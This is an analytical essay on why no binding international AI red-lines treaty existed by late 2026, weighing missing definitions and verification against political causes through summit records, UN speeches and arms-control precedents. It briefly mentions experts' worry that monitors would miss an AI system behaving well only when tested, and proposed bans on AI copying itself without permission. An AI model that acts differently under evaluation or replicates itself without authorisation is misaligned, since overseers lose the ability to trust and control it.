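# Did missing definitions and missing verification prevent an international AI treaty?

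## The missing agreement, the technical explanation and how to test it

Red lines for artificial intelligence (AI) are proposed bans on specific AI capabilities, behaviours or uses that no government or company may break, whatever the benefit. Proposals include bans on letting AI systems make nuclear launch decisions and on systems that copy themselves without human permission. In early December 2026, no binding international agreement contained such red lines. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, while a declaration or joint statement commits governments only politically.

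One explanation for the lack of an international AI treaty is technical, that nobody could state exactly what a treaty would forbid or check that other countries were obeying it. Rival political explanations hold that the leading AI powers did not want limits on themselves. Better measurement and monitoring would bring a treaty closer if the technical explanation is right, but if the political one is right, research on them could succeed completely without bringing governments any closer to an agreement.

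### What campaigners asked for and what governments produced

The best-known demand is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced at a UN meeting on 22 September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The list later grew to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and wanted them to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

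The campaign sought only a step towards a treaty by the end of 2026, although that wording suggests the treaty itself. In its answers to common questions, the Global Call for AI Red Lines said it would accept either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them. Supporters likewise described the goal as an "international political agreement" in their article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on OECD.AI, an AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The binding treaty would come afterwards, with a list of prohibitions, a means of verification and an independent body to oversee both.

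The absence of a treaty in December 2026 is not especially surprising, because fifteen months from launch to signature would have been very fast. The technical explanation accounts less well for the absence of a broad political agreement, because governments can make political commitments in loose language and without inspectors. The American and Chinese leaders did so in 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

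The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty that obliges its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets general duties but does not list forbidden capabilities.

In the autumn of 2026, international talks on AI continued but produced no prohibition. On 22 September the Dutch government published a statement in which the leaders of more than 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release. As Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), they also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 21 November,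 UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to keep talking for two more years, as the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to produce a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

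The signatories of the Dutch-published statement put verification and the response to thresholds among the tasks of a future institution, and did not ask for a finished verification system before discussing its creation. But most of them govern countries without a leading AI developer, and a government with little to give up can more easily leave the details for later.

### The technical explanation at its strongest

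James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, argued in an article that calls for an international AI agreement were premature. The article probably dates from September 2025, although the website's metadata give 31 August 2026. Lewis wrote that the first viruses designed with AI had appeared "earlier this month", and researchers announced such viruses in September 2025. If that date is right, Lewis was writing just as the red lines campaign began.

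Lewis considered two forms that an agreement on AI and biological weapons might take. Leaders could promise in general terms not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, or negotiators could set performance thresholds, measurable levels at which a rule begins to apply. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal export-control arrangement, uses such thresholds to sort missiles by range and payload. Lewis argued that AI was not yet understood well enough to produce "durable thresholds".

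The difficulty of verification made matters worse. Biological equipment is dual use, meaning it can serve peaceful or harmful purposes, and early negotiators even considered restricting breweries. Remote checking is hard without the other side's consent, and mistakes can be serious. Lewis recalled that the United States once bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons production.

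The argument is stronger when more is at stake if a party cheats. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which warns against signing any agreement with Beijing, cites the naval treaty system of the 1920s as a precedent. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy accepted limits on battleship tonnage. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, while the others had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The paper concludes that arms limits reward whichever party is willing to defect. By the same reasoning, a country that held back its AI models in good faith might find that a rival had used the time to take a decisive lead. However, the naval case fits an argument about verification imperfectly, because Japan left openly and the other navies would have learned nothing more from better inspection.

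People who want red lines concede much of the technical explanation. The OECD.AI article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* names precise definitions and reliable compliance as the two core challenges. According to the article, developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Similar worries came up at a closed-door meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that participants thought any limit on AI-driven self-improvement would look arbitrary, because the process is continuous and has already begun. They also feared that monitoring tools would miss a system that behaved well only when tested. But these sources also list rivalry between the United States and China, exemptions claimed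 for national security, and lobbying by companies as obstacles.

Lewis's argument also combines technical and political obstacles. Before discussing thresholds, the CEPA article sets out three political conditions for any agreement: a shared sense of threat, a common willingness to act on it, and a small number of participants. Lewis thought even a general promise by leaders, which needs no threshold, was unlikely because China and Russia were preoccupied and the US administration preferred to talk about trade. On this account, politics stands in the way of both possible agreements, while technical immaturity stands in the way of only the one that needs thresholds.

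### From a missing definition to a missing treaty

Governments use a treaty's definitions to work out what they would have to give up and to judge accusations of cheating by a common standard. These definitions can be awkward to draft. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed agreement against artificial superintelligence, defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely and fully test whether an AI meets that definition. The same article also addresses development that exceeds the treaty's limits without permission from its supervising body, which is easier to establish.

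The causal claim about definitions is that experts cannot describe what would be forbidden in terms that are testable and will stay valid as the technology changes. On this account, governments do not sign because they cannot tell what they would be giving up or foresee what others might later accuse them of.

The middle step is the weak one, because a definition does not have to settle every case in advance. In the method proposed in the OECD.AI article, drafters identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then work through examples to shrink the grey area between them. Diplomats sometimes keep the grey area on purpose, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. The causal claim holds only if governments insist on more precision for AI than they have accepted elsewhere.

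A second kind of disagreement over definitions is about what to fear. When Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, discussed the September 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Kevin Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. Allison argued that the two sides define "risk" differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. Even a perfect test for dangerous capabilities would not resolve that disagreement.

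Thresholds also affect who gains and who loses. Lewis noted that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Two governments can disagree about a proposed number because both understand whom it would favor.

### From missing verification to a missing treaty

Verification means collecting evidence about what the parties are doing and judging whether they are keeping the agreement. It gives the other parties grounds and time to respond to a violation, but does not itself punish anyone. States can gather evidence from a distance with their own satellites and seismometers, known as national technical means. They can also demand on-site inspections, in which people or instruments enter the other side's facilities. Some chance of an undetected violation always remains, but a government mainly needs to know whether it would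 discover a violation large enough to hurt it in time to respond.

The argument that missing verification prevented a treaty assumes that no country can get enough evidence of a rival's compliance. A country that complied while its rival cheated would then fall behind, perhaps permanently. Each country expects the other to see this risk, so neither accepts limits. This reasoning depends on how much a cheater would gain as well as how easily it could hide. If secret violations bring little advantage, countries may still sign despite poor verification.

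Whether a treaty can be verified also depends on what must be checked. When supporters of red lines doubt that developers can prove a model safe, they mean proof about everything the model might ever do. A treaty might require checking much less, such as whether a company has trained a model above a permitted size. Doubts about proving a model safe do not automatically apply to this narrower check.

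Governments may reject even a workable verification method. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) attributes the stalemate partly to China's inability to accept outside access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Because this objection is about secrecy, it would remain even if inspectors knew precisely what to look for, unless someone found a way to check compliance without seeing the weights. Chatham House finds that the United States faces no such obstacle but lacks a motive to seek a treaty, because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses.

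### Three roles a difficulty can play

Calling definitions or verification "a problem" for a treaty doesn't specify what effect the problem had. It may have blocked agreement, meaning that governments would have signed if someone had solved it. The technical explanation depends on this counterfactual claim.

A difficulty may instead have narrowed the agreement. Governments that cannot verify a broad ban sometimes settle for a smaller one, or for a ban with no inspectors, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But a gap in a treaty can have several causes. SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze American and Soviet missile numbers, did not limit the warheads each missile could carry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, Chris McGuire, a former US arms control official, attributes the omission to the overall balance it preserved,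 since the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and the United States in warheads. A verification problem might also seem a plausible reason, because a satellite can see a missile silo more easily than it can count the warheads inside.

Alternatively, a government may have cited a difficulty to justify a refusal that it had other reasons for. The difficulty can be real, but it didn't cause the refusal, because the government would have refused anyway. On McGuire's account of the AI rivalry, technical objections would largely be justifications of this kind. McGuire argues that Washington and Beijing both put leading in AI ahead of reducing its risks, and that no trailing power has ever accepted limits on a strategically critical technology before concluding that it had lost the race.

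Governments can raise the same difficulty for different reasons. A middle power might sincerely want a clearer text before signing, while a leading power cites the lack of clarity as a reason not to sign.

### Four tests

*Were similar treaties concluded despite the difficulty?* If they were, the difficulty is not enough by itself to prevent agreement. Before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, states verified major arms control treaties almost exclusively by national technical means, such as satellites. This is evidence against the claim that a treaty must have inspectors, but weaker evidence against the claim that it must have some kind of verification, since satellites already provided that. Precedents also differ in how much a state could gain by cheating, and governments may have concluded a weaker treaty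 than the one they wanted.

One test is whether talks failed even over a ban that was clearly defined and checkable. Such a failure would show that something else can prevent an agreement on its own. It would not rule out the technical difficulty as a cause in other cases, because when two obstacles are each enough to prevent an agreement, removing only one does not change the outcome.

One test is whether decision-makers cited missing definitions or verification at the time. Statements from the negotiations are better evidence than explanations that analysts construct later, and if no government raised verification while rejecting a proposal, verification probably did not decide the matter. But a government that is worried about verification and one that does not want a treaty may both say "We cannot verify this." Their conduct helps to tell them apart. A government that offers alternative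 wording, pays for research on monitoring or agrees to inspections of its own facilities is making an effort to solve the problem. If a government repeats the objection for years and rejects every remedy, there is reason to doubt its sincerity, though it may honestly find the remedies inadequate.

The test closest to an experiment is whether governments changed their positions after someone reduced the technical difficulty. If poor verification was blocking a treaty, better verification should move at least some governments towards one. If none move, the verification objection loses credibility, provided that the improvement was large enough to matter and that governments knew about it and had time to respond.

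Progress toward a treaty is hard to interpret, because agreement on verification can be a result of wanting a deal as well as a cause of one. The INF Treaty was the first major arms control treaty with binding and intrusive verification. By McGuire's account, the Soviet Union accepted it because Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that the country could no longer afford the arms race. If that is right, the decision to seek a deal came first and made inspections acceptable.

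## The reasons governments gave for declining binding AI limits, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and September 2026, governments discussed international limits on AI at summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India, in the UN Security Council and at a UN dialogue open to every member state. If missing definitions or verification were holding them back, some should have said so. Britain and Russia raised objections similar to the one about definitions. The United States, which refused most often and most firmly, instead cited innovation, sovereignty and American leadership. Most of those who raised verification were scientists and company executives who wanted an agreement.

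Governments did not vote on a binding ban on any AI capability at these meetings. They were reacting to declarations, new UN bodies and the general idea of global AI governance, so their statements are only indirect evidence of how they would have answered a proposal for a specific red line.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The first AI summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States, China and the EU signed its declaration, which recognised serious risks from the most capable models and promised cooperation but prohibited nothing. A few days earlier Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had explained why Britain would not rush to regulate AI. His first reason was a principled preference for innovation, and his second was the difficulty of writing laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". The second reason is similar to the claim that missing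 definitions prevented a treaty, but Sunak was talking about domestic law and offered it as an additional argument for a course already chosen.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments adopted another declaration, on safety, innovation and inclusion. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. They did not yet know where those thresholds should lie and planned to work that out together.

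The consensus broke in Paris in February 2025, when the United States and Britain declined to sign a non-binding summit statement. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. American officials had not yet rejected global governance itself, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

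The British government gave a different explanation. A spokesperson said that the statement did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. This was the closest any government in Paris came to a technical objection. Britain wanted to know how governance would work in practice. It cannot have been objecting that a prohibited capability was badly defined, because the statement contained no prohibitions. China, India and the EU signed the statement despite the same vagueness.

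### The Security Council in September 2025

On 24 September 2025, two days after the launch of the red lines campaign, the Security Council held an open debate on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, spoke for the United States. The UN has published an automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), so readers can check the whole speech, not just the lines journalists quoted.

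Kratsios rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies. He said broad regulation would stifle innovation, and would also concentrate power and so raise the danger of someone using AI for "tyranny and conquest". He argued that a good future depended on "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not on bureaucratic management. He also dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation, in effect denying that the problem a red line would address is serious. He then presented American AI as the "global gold standard" and described a programme for exporting it. He did not complain in the speech that the proposed limits were undefined, or question whether other countries would comply.

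Accounts of Kratsios's central sentence differ by one word. The UN's press summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, says he rejected centralized control "in" global governance, while *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) says he rejected centralized control "and" global governance. In Klare's version, the United States rejected global governance altogether, and Kratsios's later speeches leave little doubt that this was the policy. The policy did not rule out every international use of AI, since Trump had proposed using AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons the day before Kratsios's UN remarks.

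Earlier that afternoon, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had told the Council that countries might not trust each other and that agreements between them therefore "need to be verifiable". He said that researchers were working on software and hardware for this purpose. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said that nobody could supervise AI systems without transparent algorithms and that a lack of trust between countries was an obstacle. Both wanted more international action. Kratsios, who spoke later, did not address the verification problem.

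Russia cited the lack of agreed definitions as one of several reasons to keep AI out of the UN Security Council. Its representative said that moving the discussion there was premature because the specialised UN bodies on military AI, chiefly the group of experts on autonomous weapons, had "yet to develop a common understanding of even the most basic issues, including terminology". The representative also doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's mandate and complained that Western states were overrepresented there and might impose rules that preserved their technological lead.

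Russia's representative objected that Western proposals divided uses of AI into good and bad, and asked "who will decide what is responsible use and what is not?" This objection was about who had the power to set the definitions, so a more precise definition would not resolve it if the same small group of countries had written it.

### New Delhi and Geneva in 2026

The American position had hardened by the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said there on 20 February 2026, according to the AFP report *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (SpaceDaily, 2026). His reasons were mostly familiar: bureaucracy, centralised control and the risk of tyranny in the name of safety. He added that a focus on "speculative risks" protected established companies from competition and kept developing countries out of the AI economy. He also welcomed the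 change in the summit's name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact".

The United States still took part in the UN's first full Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, but sent only working-level officials. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

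The preparations for Geneva also suggest that no prohibition emerged partly because many governments were seeking access to AI rather than limits on it. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions that countries need to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, finds the same priority in the statements delivered at the meeting, which shared the theme of access to the technology. Participants often called for coordination but said little about where states might keep AI from becoming a threat to peace.

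The United States was willing to make joint statements about AI. In June 2026, two weeks before the Geneva meeting, it and 34 other countries signed one endorsing a pro-growth approach. Its objections were to an agreement's content and to who would run it.

### New York in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 22 September Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he was "not going to stifle growth" of a technology that he thought would outdo the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He promised that the United States would watch AI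 closely through its own Department of Justice and continue to lead the world in it.

The next day, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on the risks of the most advanced models, including loss of human control. The French foreign minister asked countries to write common rules within the UN. Kratsios replied for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios added that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by Shang and Tan (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Anadolu Ajansı reported in *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* that Kratsios said countries should instead develop their own rules.

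Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also gave the Council a proposal that addressed both technical difficulties. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for evaluating advanced models and verifying commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities. No report of Kratsios's speech describes the United States objecting that such a ban would be too vague or impossible to check.

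Russia had cited the expert group's lack of agreed terms as a reason to keep the subject of autonomous weapons out of the Security Council, but it held the same position a year later, after the group had agreed on a working definition. The group adopted that definition in a consensus report in early September. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by a Russian legal news agency, records that Russia's deputy representative, Alexander Repkin, praised the definition in the Council. Repkin then used the group's progress as a reason for the Council to stay out, arguing that it should not undermine the group's good work. The definition may still have mattered to Russia in the Geneva talks.

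Repkin also said that states decide at the national level what form human control over AI should take. Repkin listed possible forms, including limits on the types of target, limits on where and how long a system may operate, and the ability to switch it off. Russia could evidently describe human control in some detail, but it did not want others to choose the version that would apply to it.

### The stated reasons, classified

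The table covers statements in which a government declined a proposal, resisted a forum or set conditions. Many fit more than one category. "Definition" includes any complaint that terms or rules were unclear, and this broad scope favors the technical explanation.

| Speaker | Date and occasion | Short quotation | Kind of reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, UK | October 2023, speech before Bletchley | "something we don't yet fully understand" | Innovation; definition | Prime minister's speech |
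| JD Vance, US | February 2025, Paris summit | "excessive regulation" | Innovation | SpaceDaily |
| Government spokesperson, UK | February 2025, Paris summit | "enough practical clarity on global governance" (found lacking) | Definition; other (national security) | Government statement |
| Michael Kratsios, US | 24 September 2025, Security Council | "the independence and sovereignty of nations" | Sovereignty; innovation; national advantage; other (denial of the risk) | United Nations |
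| Representative of Russia | 24 September 2025, Security Council | "even the most basic issues, including terminology" | Choice of forum; definition | United Nations |
| Ma Zhaoxu, China | 24 September 2025, Security Council | "norms and standards based on broad consensus" | Choice of forum (as a condition) | United Nations |
| Michael Kratsios, US | 20 February 2026, New Delhi summit | "bureaucracies and centralised control" | Innovation; other (fear of tyranny) | SpaceDaily |
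| Donald Trump, US | 22 September 2026, General Assembly | "I'm not going to stifle growth" | Innovation; national advantage | Xinhua |
| Michael Kratsios, US | 23 September 2026, Security Council | "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" | Sovereignty | Center on International Cooperation |
| Alexander Repkin, Russia | 23 September 2026, Security Council | "at the national level" (translated) | Choice of forum; sovereignty | RAPSI |

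The table lists missing definitions as a reason three times, never for the United States and never as a government's only reason. It lists no government that cited missing verification. India and the EU have no row because they supported international governance at these meetings and gave no reason for declining it.

### Support for the UN and support for a ban

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which is a weaker claim than the common description of China as the great power that wants global AI rules. Chinese officials speak warmly of international institutions but are much less specific about prohibitions. In 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for the UN to play a central role and asked countries to keep AI under human control. The closest he came to a red line was a call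 to prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention.

A year later China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, again backed the UN as the main channel and hoped for an early governance framework with broad consensus. According to a Xinhua report, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu also insisted that humans must always keep the final decision over military AI. But he gave as much attention to each country's right to choose its own AI products and to the harm from exclusive technological clubs, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions. The speech as reported did not propose a binding ban on any AI capability.

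CSIS sees self-interest in both positions. In its analysis, Washington wants to set the world's rules in practice by spreading American technology, while Beijing wants to use the UN, where decisions by consensus would dilute American influence. China has also created its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. China's support for the organization is weak evidence that it would let the organization forbid anything Chinese developers wanted to do.

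India's position was similarly general. Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" and said that governance should also promote innovation. The EU went further. It wanted rules grounded in international human rights law, and the European Commission joined the Dutch-published call for mandatory testing. Such a rule would require models to be tested before release but would not ban building them.

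Britain moved closer to the EU's position over the period. In 2025 its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Security Council that the only way forward was "resilience", which meant learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society. In September 2026 the foreign secretary said that governments must ensure AI systems are safe and AI companies transparent, and that the benefits of AI depended on regulation. The emphasis had changed, but this was again not support for an international prohibition.

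Some governments asked for specific bans in the 2025 debate. Portugal supported the treaty against lethal autonomous weapons that the UN Secretary-General had requested by 2026. Pakistan wanted to prohibit applications without meaningful human control, and Sierra Leone wanted to ban using generative AI tools against civilians. These proposals all dealt with weapons and war. Bengio, rather than a government, brought up the wider red lines campaign.

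### What leaders accepted without solving either problem

The United States and China reached three limited political understandings on AI between 2024 and 2026 without first agreeing on a definition or a verification system.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not say what human control requires. It could mean that a person must approve a launch that a computer has recommended, or that no AI may have a part in the recommendation. They also provided no way to verify compliance, which would have required each country to let foreigners inspect some of its most secret systems. The lack of verification probably mattered little because neither leader had much reason to hand the decision to a machine.

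In September 2026 the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal. On 23 September Bengio was still asking the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Two governments can open a line of communication before agreeing on what belongs on it, and work that out through use, because a disputed call does them very little harm, much less than a disputed accusation that one of them has broken a ban.

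In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi reached understandings on "minimum guardrails" for AI and on keeping humans in military AI decisions. "Minimum guardrails" is an example of constructive ambiguity because it commits the leaders to the idea that some limits should exist without naming a capability that either side must give up. The loose wording let Trump agree without contradicting what he had told the UN General Assembly two months earlier, that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", as Global Times reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

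Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities. In September 2026, Trump proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence in general, and Kratsios adopted the term the next day when rejecting global control. Neither speech, as reported, defined it. Trump's usage covers spam filters as well as systems that could outwit their makers, so the term would be useless in a treaty that banned one and allowed the other. The lack of a definition did not prevent Trump from taking a firm position on who should control the technology.

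### How far to trust the stated reasons

Once the United States had rejected global governance of AI as a whole, it did not need to explain what was wrong with any particular ban. It would probably have been silent on technical matters whether or not officials privately thought a ban could work, so its silence is not evidence that verification did not matter to them.

Governments also choose their public reasons to suit their audience. If an official says that a rival would cheat, others can reply that both sides should accept inspections, which the official may strongly oppose. An appeal to sovereignty avoids that reply. Officials may therefore have worried about Chinese cheating far more than their speeches suggest. Alternatively, a government may simply want to win the race but find it more respectable to talk about innovation and freedom.

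Changes in a government's position are better evidence of why it declined binding limits than the reasons it gave. According to CSIS, between 2019 and 2024 the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles, helped found the Global Partnership on AI, signed the Bletchley Declaration, led a General Assembly resolution and backed the Council of Europe's treaty. By September 2025 it opposed the whole approach. A new administration had taken office with different views about risk, regulation and international bodies, but AI had not become any harder to define or monitor.

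This comparison counts against the technical explanation, but only for general governance. The texts that earlier administrations supported did not ban specific AI capabilities, so nobody knows whether the Biden administration would have accepted red lines or asked how to verify them. China's position is untested for the same reason. As long as the United States refuses, Beijing can support global governance without saying which models it would stop building or what foreign inspectors could see. Governments would be most likely to raise technical objections while negotiating the text of a ban, and no such negotiation on general AI capabilities had begun.

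## How treaties bind states without exact definitions

Negotiators in other fields have often written binding rules before anyone could define exactly what they feared. They have left a disputed term open, prohibited an activity based on its purpose, recorded an agreed interpretation outside the treaty text, or settled a general aim first and the duties later. States have signed agreements of all four types, but some of these techniques suit a ban better than others.

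### Leaving a term open

The simplest form of constructive ambiguity is leaving an important word undefined. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, does not define where outer space begins. Diplomats also use ambiguity to get past a dispute that would otherwise stop a vote. In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which ordered Iraq to account for its weapons and cooperate with inspectors. The Council warned of "serious consequences" but did not specify whether governments needed a second resolution before using force. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, treats this ambiguity as intentional.

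Inspectors were back in Iraq within weeks. Four months later the United States and Britain invaded, claiming that existing resolutions authorized them to do so, which France and Russia denied. The open wording had made inspections possible but had not settled the dispute about war. Even so, in *Still agreeing to disagree*, Byers identifies five forms of constructive ambiguity in Council resolutions and rejects the view that it is a design weakness.

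The Budapest Memorandum of 1994 is a harder case for defenders of ambiguity. Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Ukraine gave up the weapons, but Russia later invaded. The English text offers security "assurances", which American officials considered weaker than guarantees, while the Russian and Ukrainian texts use a word that also means "guarantees". *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28* (Soldatenko, 2023) argues that the drafters made the document deliberately ambiguous to help the signatories achieve significant goals.

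The promise to respect Ukraine's borders, which Russia broke, was clear, but what the other signatories had to do about a violation was ambiguous. More exact wording might have given Ukraine a stronger claim to assistance, but the United States would probably not have signed it.

### Forbidding by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose instead of listing forbidden germs. Article I, as reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, forbids the parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production" in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Its second paragraph forbids weapons and equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

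Lawyers call a rule that bans things according to their purpose a general purpose criterion. Under such a rule, a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne of it milled into a breathable powder, because that has no medical use.

The criterion also covers agents that nobody knew about in 1972, when genetic engineering had barely begun. A virus assembled today from synthetic DNA is still a biological agent, and the text makes its method of production irrelevant. A party that built one as a weapon would breach Article I, whether or not AI had helped design it. Britain proposed the test of types and quantities in a 1969 draft, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

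The disadvantage of defining a weapon by its purpose is that somebody has to judge the purpose. A government can describe a weapons programme as defensive research, and the microbes may look the same either way. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* also notes grey areas around formulations and applications that differ from historical ones. The definition was easier to write, but it made violations harder to prove. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining the treaty, and it denied that the programme existed rather than arguing that the treaty allowed it. This suggests that the weak point was detection, not the definition.

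### Agreeing interpretations alongside the text

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention does not expressly forbid using biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned their use, but many states had reserved a right to retaliate with them. In 1996 the parties to the convention closed this gap without amending the treaty, by declaring at a review conference that any use for non-peaceful purposes would effectively violate Article I. They had already confirmed in 1986 that the article applied to artificially created agents. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), a guide from the UN's disarmament office, describes how the parties have gradually elaborated the treaty through such additional understandings.

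Negotiators can also do this before anyone signs. The negotiators of the 1977 ENMOD convention, which bans hostile manipulation of the environment, recorded separately that "widespread" meant covering several hundred square kilometres.

This technique would suit the OECD.AI proposal to define red lines through clear examples. Governments could sign a short prohibition and attach a list of cases they all agree it does or does not cover. But review conferences usually work by consensus, so a single government can block a new interpretation. The government most likely to block it is one whose conduct it would make illegal.

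### Setting aims first and duties later

In a framework convention, governments agree on a general aim and on institutions, and leave specific duties to later protocols or decisions. The ozone and climate treaties both began this way, with very different results.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. The parties promised "appropriate measures" against human activities likely to damage the ozone layer, but did not have to reduce production of any chemical. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that scientists suspected of destroying ozone, appeared only in an annex about research. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

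In September 1987, thirty months after the convention, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It named five CFCs and three related chemicals called halons, and required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the CFCs by the end of the century. It entered into force in January 1989, and in 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate the CFCs. Negotiators had signed the protocol before scientists published the aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs.

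Several conditions sped up this sequence. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the substitutes. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols and was pressing for cuts. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

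The climate treaties took much longer. In May 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but they did not say how much warming would be dangerous. The convention entered into force in March 1994. In December 1997 the Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries binding emissions targets, on average about 5% below 1990 levels. The protocol did not enter into force until February 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The parties first adopted a formal temperature goal, 2°C above pre-industrial levels, in Cancún in December 2010. They put one in a treaty in Paris in December 2015, 23 years after adopting the convention, when they agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement still lets each country choose its own emissions target.

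The missing definition of "dangerous" does not explain the delay. Governments accepted binding targets in Kyoto thirteen years before they agreed on a temperature, and that agreement did not lead them to accept stricter ones. The main disputes were about cost and fairness. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and had no cheap replacement. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for rich countries without also setting them for developing ones.

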